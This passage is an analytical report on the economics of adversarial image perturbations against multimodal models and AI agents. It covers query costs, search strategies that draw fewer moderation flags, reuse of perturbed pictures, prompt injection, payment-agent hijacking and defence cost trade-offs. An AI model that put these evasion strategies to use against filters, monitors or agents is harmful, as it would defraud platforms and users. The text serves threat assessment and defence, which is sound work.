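Attacks that search by querying the target cost far more. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) estimates that the best query attack tested would cost about $20 per image at the prices of Google's image recognition service. Monitoring for near-duplicate queries would raise that cost, because an attacker would have to send enough unrelated pictures to displace the suspicious ones from the service's stored history. If the service stores 10,000 queries per account, the paper estimates that the attack would need about 970,000 queries and cost about $1,500. Storing that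 history would cost the service about $0.0007 per user per month.

The label-only attack by Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues needs a median of 2.7 million queries, so at the same price per query it would cost about $4,200 per image even without this defence.

For content filters, the price of a query may matter less than the response to it. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore count two kinds of cost:

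cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

An attacker makes Q_total queries, each with an ordinary cost of c₀. The filter recognises Q_flagged of them as forbidden content, and each of those carries an extra cost of c_flagged, such as a suspended account. One estimate, based on the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, is that a flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

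An attacker who wants to avoid being flagged may choose a search that takes more queries. Suppose the attacker is looking for the point, among 1,000 possible positions, at which the filter stops flagging a picture. A binary search needs about ten queries, and the filter flags roughly half of them. If the attacker instead starts from the harmless side and moves one position at a time, the search may take hundreds of queries, but the filter flags only the last one.

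Debenedetti and colleagues attacked a commercial detector of sexual images with a method designed to trigger fewer flags. An ordinary attack needed 225 queries, of which the detector flagged 172. Their method needed 311, of which it flagged 79. If a platform restricts an account after seven violations, as Facebook did, the ordinary attack uses up 25 accounts and theirs uses up 12. At an assumed $2 per account, the ordinary attack costs $50 per image and theirs costs $24. The perturbations were also large enough to notice.

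*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) develops a more general way to balance cheap and expensive queries. But *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender.

Transfer attacks avoid these costs, apart from any queries the attacker sends to test the finished picture.

### From one attack to a million

Suppose a specialist needs 40 hours at $100 an hour to set up a published attack, so the setup cost, F, is $4,000. Each attempt costs 1.6 cents for computing and 10 cents for delivery, and 60% of attempts succeed. The table compares this case with one where F is only $200, perhaps because an AI agent does most of the setup. The labour, delivery and agent costs are assumptions.

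| Attempts | Cost per success, F = $4,000 | Cost per success, F = $200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6,667 | $334 |
| 100 | $67 | $3.53 |
| 10,000 | $0.86 | $0.23 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.20 | $0.19 |

Preparation accounts for almost the whole cost of a single attack, and the price of computing hardly matters. Over a million attempts, preparation adds less than a cent to the cost of each success. Cheaper preparation therefore helps small attackers most. It cuts the cost per success by 95% for 100 attempts and by about 3% for a million.

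The figures for one attempt divide the whole cost by 0.6 successes, as if an attacker who failed had to prepare again. An attacker who can keep trying pays for preparation only once and expects to spend F + c/p, or about $4,000, to get one success, where F is the cost of preparation, c is the cost of each attempt and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds.

Reusing a perturbation lowers c. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), which surveys attacks on reinforcement learning agents rather than multimodal models, separates the computation needed to prepare an attack from the computation needed to carry it out. It lists universal perturbations as needing a lot of computation to prepare but no further computation when the attacker applies them.

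For images, however, reusing a perturbation saves only a third of a cent in computing per photograph, and more deliveries fail. On GPT-4o, the universal perturbations of Lu and colleagues worked on 61.7% of new photographs, while M-Attack, which runs a separate search for each photograph, worked on 91.2%. If each delivery costs 10 cents, each success costs at least 16 cents with a reused perturbation and about 11 cents with separate searches. Reuse is more useful when the attacker has no time to compute, as with live speech.

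Reusing a whole picture can save more. An attacker can compute several pictures, test them on the target model and distribute only one that works. If 60% of the pictures work and each test costs an assumed 1 cent, finding one costs about 4 cents on average. The attacker can then show the same picture to thousands of agents and pay only for delivery. Reuse is less reliable if the agents ask different questions or resize the picture differently.

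An AI agent can change both kinds of cost. It lowers F if it can set up the attack or adapt it to a defence. In 2025, the best agents in AutoAdvExBench managed this for 37% of real defences. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) argues that AI will raise attackers' success rate per unit of cost, partly because they can reuse tools that others built for harmless purposes. But adopting AI has a fixed cost, which *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) includes in its economic model of attackers and defenders.

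An agent that works on each target separately also adds its own fees to c. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from another kind of attack, a search of half a million Enron emails for passwords and other secrets. The search cost $1.50 with a conventional tool and $60 to $100 with the cheapest language models. One language model found more than 600 passwords, and the conventional tool found just over 300. Carlini and colleagues calculate that the extra expense pays off if a password is worth more than $0.40. They also note that GPT-4o mini was more precise than the original GPT-4 at a hundredth of the price, so such fees can fall quickly.

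They define the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing it. In the notation used here, if each success brings in G, the attacker breaks even after

n = F / (pG − c)

attempts. In the example above, with G = $5, the attacker needs about 1,390 attempts if preparation costs $4,000 and 70 if it costs $200. If G is only $0.15, the expected income of 9 cents per attempt doesn't cover the 11.6 cents it costs, so the attack loses money however cheap the preparation is.

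### Cheaper ways to get the same result

An attacker has no reason to compute a perturbation if something simpler works as well. Suppose an employee wants an expenses agent to refund $78 for an $18 café receipt. The employee could:

- Perturb the photograph so that the model reads $78. This needs preparation and often fails. Omni-Attack's best rate for text on GPT-4o was 38.5%.
- Edit the photograph so that it really shows $78. This takes a few minutes in an image editor, and the model only has to read the receipt correctly.
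- Add a written instruction telling the agent to approve $78. This takes even less time but works only if the agent obeys it.
- Submit a genuine $78 receipt for a private meal. This needs no technical skill, and the picture contains nothing to detect.

Suppose editing a receipt takes five minutes at $30 an hour and always succeeds, so each success costs $2.50. If the perturbation attack has the same costs as before and a success rate of 38.5%, it becomes cheaper only after about 4,700 receipts. Editing the receipts with a program would probably remove that advantage.

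The perturbed receipt's one benefit to the employee is that they can blame the model for misreading a genuine document. But an auditor who compares it with the refund will see that the amounts differ, whereas the edited receipt matches the refund.

The simplest way to make a model describe a dog on a beach is to send it a photograph of one. A perturbation is worth the effort only if a person has to see something else, such as an ordinary product photograph in an online shop. Even then, visible text may be a better choice if nobody watches the agent's screen, since it has worked better than perturbations against closed models.

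Evidence from real attacks suggests that attackers choose simpler methods. Apruzzese and colleagues found no incident in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector was uncertain about 9,000 web pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. They examined a small sample of the others and found evasion techniques known for decades.

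This evidence is limited because victims may never notice or report a nearly invisible attack, and the phishing data came from one company over one month. The evidence also predates agents that shop or operate a computer, which give attackers more to gain from a perturbed image.

### What defence costs

A defender who cleans every input pays for all the harmless ones as well. Cleaning is worthwhile if

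a · s · D > k + (1 − a) · q · m

Here, a is the share of inputs that are attacks, s is the share of attacks that cleaning stops, and D is the loss from a successful attack. Cleaning one input costs k, cleaning spoils the answer for a share q of harmless inputs, and each spoiled answer costs m.

In the earlier example, a service receives a million pictures, of which 100 are perturbed. If cleaning each picture takes one second on a card that costs $0.48 an hour, the computing costs $133. If cleaning also spoils 1% of answers, and each spoiled answer costs 10 cents, that adds about $1,000. If cleaning works as well as the best method did against IAU-FOA in Jia and colleagues' tests, it stops about 27 of the 100 attacks, and the service pays about $42 for each one stopped.

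The cost of stopping an attack depends mostly on how common attacks are. It would be about $0.42 if one picture in 100 were perturbed, and about $4,200 if only one in a million were. Cheaper computing makes little difference. A median filter takes almost no computing and stopped nearly as many attacks in the same tests, but if it also spoiled 1% of answers, each attack stopped would still cost about $40.

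The service can save much more by cleaning only the pictures that lead to a risky action, such as a payment. If those pictures are 1% of the total and include every attack, the cost per attack stopped falls from $42 to $0.42.

Making the model itself robust involves a similar trade-off. Samsinger and colleagues compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained classifier from Mądry and colleagues. The adversarially trained one was less accurate on clean images (87.3% versus 95.2%) and made fewer errors overall only if at least 17% of inputs were attacks.

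The same calculation gives a lower threshold for a multimodal model. In Malik and colleagues' tests of LLaVA, the robustly pretrained encoder lowered accuracy on clean questions by 2.7 percentage points and raised it on attacked ones by 25.9. It therefore improves overall accuracy when more than 2.7 / (2.7 + 25.9), or 9.4%, of inputs are attacks.

Both calculations assume that every error costs the same. Raff, Benaroch and Farris point out in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that an error caused by an attacker can cost far more. A customer who receives a loan by mistake may return the money, while a fraudster may have moved it abroad. If an error caused by an attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the threshold for LLaVA falls from 9.4% to about 0.1%. For a service with 100 attacks per million inputs to reach the threshold, such an error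 would have to cost about 1,000 times as much.

Raff and colleagues write that robust training can easily need 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. The three-step adversarial training described earlier needs roughly four times as much, so the amount depends heavily on the method. A developer who downloads a robust encoder avoids most of this extra computing. Other defences add to the cost of every answer. Assuming a model's answer costs 0.1 cents, randomised smoothing with 1,000 noisy copies raises the cost to $1.

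Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies have no immediate need for robust models, because attacks are unlikely or other measures work better. For instance, an expenses system could compare each claim with the card payment. This check would catch both perturbed and edited receipts, so its cost is spread over several kinds of fraud. It would miss a private meal claimed as a business expense, because the amounts would match.

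## Whether cheap, automated attacks raise the threat

The evidence so far suggests an argument for treating small perturbations as a growing threat:

1. Deployed models fail under small perturbations.
2. Making the perturbations is cheap.
3. Making them needs little skill.
4. Some attackers gain more from them than from other methods.
5. Defenders will not cancel the advantage in time.
6. Therefore, threat assessments should rise.

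A company can estimate its expected loss from a kind of attack as n × p × D, where n is the number of attempts, p is the share that cause harm and D is the average damage. The first premise concerns p, while low costs, low skill requirements and high gains raise n. If nobody has a reason to attack a product, the expected loss stays near zero even if p is high.

The premises also have to hold for the same product and the same attacker. Researchers have used small perturbations to make closed models misdescribe pictures and to make open models take harmful actions. Together, these results don't show that anyone can make a closed model take a harmful action this way.

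### Failures and their price

The transfer attacks on GPT, Claude and Gemini worked despite whatever processing the models' developers apply to incoming images. M-Attack-V2 made GPT-6 Astra describe something like the chosen target 60% of the time. The first premise is therefore well supported for false descriptions, but less so for misread text, chosen sentences in speech and the actions of agents.

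An attack on one kind of input to a multimodal model can succeed even if the attacker leaves the others unchanged. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that redundant information, such as a correct product title beside a perturbed photograph, doesn't necessarily protect the model (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

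The second premise holds for computing, which costs a few cents per successful attack, but preparation can cost far more. It therefore holds mainly for attackers who work at scale or can download a finished tool.

### What real attackers do

Apruzzese and colleagues doubt that attackers have any use for such methods. Their paper, written by researchers and security practitioners, followed a 2022 seminar where several people from industry said that real attackers guess. They reason that an attacker will choose the cheapest way to reach a goal, so a defender should prepare first for the most likely attacks.

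They studied three cases:

- A commercial phishing detector. Vassilev and colleagues, who include one of the same researchers, report that the team identified 100 adversarial pages among those the detector was unsure about. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images.
- A contest to evade another phishing detector. The teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of the field.
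- Facebook's spam filter. It has several layers, each of which combines machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks that depend on volume, such as long series of queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The verdict draws on several layers and comes with a delay, so a spammer gets little feedback.

The Facebook case shows the limits of testing a single model, because a spammer has to get past every layer of defence. Yet 78 of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed considered only deep learning.

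Identity fraudsters also prefer simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues report that the face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or showed pictures of someone else. US prosecutors later said that a man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

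These cases are good evidence about phishing, spam and identity fraud between 2020 and 2022. They don't prove that nobody computes perturbations, and Apruzzese and colleagues say in their slides that they can't prove it yet. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the observation for systems that detect network intrusions, but it relies on Apruzzese's earlier work and adds no new search for incidents.

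An attacker can also compute a perturbation without gradients, by trying random changes and keeping the best one. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who does this, and the Square Attack works the same way on images. So even if real attacks don't use gradients, they could still use this kind of automated search.

### Whether automation removes the skill barrier

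Attackers have several reasons to prefer simple methods, and automation weakens only some of them.

| Reason to use a simple method | What automation changes |
|---|---|
| Computing perturbations takes expertise and time | An AI agent can do much of the work |
| The attacker cannot inspect the model | Little, unless the product uses a downloadable model |
| Other layers also check the input | An agent can try more variants, but the attempts may raise an alarm |
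| The simple method already works | Nothing, and the simple method gets cheaper too |

The expertise barrier is probably falling. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes how the coding agent Claude Code can write and run scripts on demand. Installing it may still daunt some people, but RAND expects this obstacle to shrink quickly, partly because chatbots can help. RAND studied hacking, but setting up a published perturbation attack is also largely a matter of getting code to run.

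Some of the skill that attacks require may still be needed to build the software that automates them. Anthropic analyzed people who use its models for cyberattacks, and expects the most dangerous to differ from the rest in the software they build around a model. The agents in AutoAdvExBench likewise relied on steps that experts had designed.

Automation can change which attack is the better choice even if it makes every method cheaper. Suppose a perturbation attack costs $4,000 to prepare and a simple trick costs $200. If an agent cuts both costs by 95%, they fall to $200 and $10, and the difference shrinks from $3,800 to $190. An attacker who would earn $1,000 more from the perturbation should then switch to it from the trick, but one who would earn nothing extra should keep using the trick.

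Automation therefore resolves the part of the objection about skill. It doesn't show that perturbations achieve anything a simpler method can't, so the argument still depends on the fourth premise.

### What the lack of known incidents shows

Nobody has yet documented a criminal attack on a deployed multimodal model with a nearly invisible perturbation. How much this shows depends on how likely such an attack is to become public. Suppose there have been k attacks, and each had an independent probability d that someone noticed it, recognised the cause and reported it. The chance of no reports at all is

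(1 − d)ᵏ

If each attack has a probability d = 1% of leaving a public trace, 100 attacks would leave none 37% of the time, but 300 would leave none only 5% of the time. In general, finding no public trace is strong evidence that there have been no more than about 3/d attacks.

| Chance that an attack becomes public | Number of attacks that silence makes unlikely |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than about 30 |
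| 1% | More than about 300 |
| 0.1% | More than about 3,000 |

Nobody knows d, but it must vary between products. A person who receives a slightly wrong description may never notice, while a customer whose agent pays a stranger will probably complain. Even then, the company may blame an ordinary model error. To find the real cause, investigators would need the exact picture and a reason to suspect it. They could then add slight noise to it and see whether the false answer disappears.

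Agents that shop or pay are new, so the lack of recorded attacks on them is weak evidence about what will happen once millions of people use them.

The phishing study gives more direct evidence, because its researchers went looking for attacks. If the 100 adversarial pages were a random sample and 3% of all such pages contained an optimised perturbation, the chance of finding none would be about 5%. But the researchers examined pages with uncertain detector scores. A highly effective perturbation would have given its page a confidently harmless score and so kept it out of the sample. The study is therefore weaker evidence about fully successful attacks than about those that nearly failed.

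The absence of known incidents makes frequent, damaging attacks on established products unlikely. Rare attacks remain possible, as do common ones that do too little damage for anyone to investigate.

### Who would gain more from a perturbation

Most attackers have easier options than misleading a model's vision. Someone who already has a working password, for example, would not need to do it. In the year to August 2026, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: exploiting public-facing applications, exploiting remote services, misusing valid accounts or sending phishing messages. The figure comes from the annual report of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as described in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

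A perturbation can have an advantage over visible instructions if someone who could stop the attack also sees the picture. For example, an online marketplace's staff might review product photographs before shoppers' AI agents see them. The staff would reject a photograph containing written instructions to the agents, but might approve a perturbed one that looks normal. If the perturbation then makes agents choose that product, the seller earns money from the attack.

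The seller could also buy advertisements, post false reviews or lower the price. The perturbation is worthwhile only if it brings in more than these alternatives, after allowing for failed attempts and the risk of a ban. No study has measured whether it does. The fourth premise is plausible for a few kinds of attacker, but it has much less support than the first two.

### Whether defenders can keep up

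Progress in making the models themselves robust has been slow and uneven. Vassilev and colleagues warn that adversarial training may require too much computation as models combine more kinds of input, because the number of combinations grows. They also cite a proof that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly. The fifth premise would be true if defenders had to wait for a robust model.

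But a designer can assume that any picture from a stranger might mislead the model, and limit what the model can do. For prompt injection, where an attacker's instructions reach a model through its input, Vassilev and colleagues suggest using several models with different permissions or restricting how models interact with untrusted data. The same measures would limit the harm from a perturbed picture. A spending limit is much quicker to add than a robust encoder.

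Such limits make an agent less convenient. Users may start to approve every request without reading it, and companies that advertise independent agents have a reason to ask for fewer approvals. Some tools already skip approval by default, as in Trail of Bits' attack. The fifth premise is therefore more likely to hold for products that give a model broad powers without checking how it uses them.

### The comparison with AI-assisted hacking

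Since September 2026, the NCSC has seen a marked rise in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency found these attackers exploit no new weaknesses. The agents work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from their failures and cost little to run. Many attackers combine the agents with cheap open models.

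This supports the part of the argument about perturbations that says a threat can grow because a known attack becomes cheaper, even if nobody invents a new one. Adversarial perturbations have been known since 2013, but that is no reason to dismiss them. The two kinds of attack differ in other respects.

| | AI-assisted hacking | Small perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | Leaked passwords, faulty settings and similar errors | The way neural networks process input |
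| Available fix | Standard security practice prevents nearly all of it | No complete fix for the model |
| Traces | Many requests, which are easy to detect | Sometimes only one picture |
| Real use | Widespread | No documented criminal use |

Perturbations look more worrying than attacks by agents because fewer fixes are available and they leave fewer traces. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* describes NCSC advice that includes keeping detailed logs and limiting the number of requests. These measures can catch an agent that repeatedly probes a website, but they do little against a transfer attack.

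However, hacking agents made an existing criminal business cheaper. The security company Infrawatch has found 10,848 services running the agents' software on 8,105 computers, according to Infosecurity Magazine. There is no comparable business in perturbations for automation to expand. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals. If so, criminals will probably automate their current methods first and turn to perturbations only where those methods stop working.

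The attacks the NCSC had seen by November were not novel, but capabilities are still rising. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models have since solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, even though the institute had planted no flaw for them to find. On 1 December, the NCSC called this a significant step up and told organisations to reassess their risk.

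### How official frameworks treat these attacks

Official frameworks cover perturbations but contain little about how much effort attackers need to make them. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by criteria including the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They describe white-box, query and transfer attacks, and note that recent query attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. They deliberately do not cover how an organisation should decide whether to use an AI system given these attacks.

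They do mention effort when they discuss testing, which they consider useful because it can block many forms of attack. The remaining attacks may then take too much effort or skill for most attackers. This lowers n in the expected loss, even if some attacks would still succeed.

*ATLAS* (2026), the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, labels each technique by maturity. It labels transfer attacks "Demonstrated" and changing an input by hand "Realized", which fits the finding that real attackers use simple methods. Obtaining existing attack software is also "Realized", and MITRE warns that attackers could use libraries written for research. But that entry also covers general-purpose tools, so its label does not show that criminals have computed perturbations.

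The catalogue's entry for transfer attacks lists only predictive AI, such as classifiers, although researchers have used transfer attacks against many generative models. A company searching the catalogue for threats to its assistant could overlook this entry. The entry on indirect prompt injection applies to generative models and covers malicious multimedia, so it may include some perturbed images. The transfer entry has no field for cost or skill.

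The NCSC has also paid more attention to other ways of attacking AI systems. Its 2025 assessment, quoted in ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, gave prompt injection, software vulnerabilities and supply chain attacks as examples, but not perturbations.

Some AI developers now test for adversarial risks before they release a model, according to Vassilev and colleagues. One method is red teaming, in which testers attack the model themselves. Anthropic goes further in assessing attackers' abilities by analyzing the techniques people request and the software they build. But its analysis covers people who use a model to attack others, not those who attack the model by perturbing images. For perturbations, a developer could report the success rate and how many hours and dollars its testers spent on each success.

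### Three products with the same success rate

The table shows how much damage might follow if attackers sent 1,000 perturbed pictures to each of three products and 60% of the pictures misled the model. The 24% for the payment agent is the share of harmful commands that took effect in the AgentHijack tests. The other figures are assumptions.

| Product | Pictures that mislead the model | Share of these that cause harm | Damage each time | Total damage |
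|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo-description assistant | 600 | 5% | $1 | $30 |
| Automated image moderation | 600 | 10% | $10 | $600 |
| Payment agent without confirmation | 600 | 24% | $200 | $28,800 |
| Payment agent with confirmation | 600 | 1% | $200 | $1,200 |

At the same success rate, the damage is almost 1,000 times as high for the unrestricted payment agent as for the assistant. Real attackers would widen this gap by sending more pictures to the payment agent, rather than equal numbers to all three.

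A sighted user of the photo-description assistant can usually see that an answer is wrong, and an attacker seldom earns anything by causing the mistake. The fourth premise therefore fails here, so a high success rate alone is a poor reason to raise the threat assessment. Errors are more likely to harm blind users, who can't compare the answer with the picture, but an attacker would still need a motive.

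Attackers have a clear motive to evade image moderation, and any model answer that lets a banned picture through is enough. In the table, 60% of pictures mislead the model and 10% of those get past the other checks, so each attempt has a 6% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, 50 variants give a 95% chance that at least one gets through. The platform can lower this chance by suspending the account after a few violations.

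However, visible changes usually work just as well for these attackers, as they did for the advertisers on Chinese platforms, so small perturbations add little. Small perturbations would be more useful to someone who wants a filter to flag a harmless picture, for example to get a rival's account suspended. The change would need to be nearly invisible so that the rival would post the picture without noticing anything odd.

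The payment agent best supports the argument that cheap, automated attacks raise the threat, because each success can bring in money directly and one picture may reach many agents. In the table's example, an attempt against the unrestricted agent yields $28.80 on average, far more than the computing and delivery costs assumed earlier. Even at a 1% success rate, an attempt would yield 48 cents on average, so making the model more robust might not be enough to discourage an attacker.

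The 60% rate is realistic for such an agent only if the attacker can download its model or a closely related one. For agents built on closed models, visible text is the more urgent problem. Requiring the user to confirm each new payee would reduce the damage from both kinds of attack.
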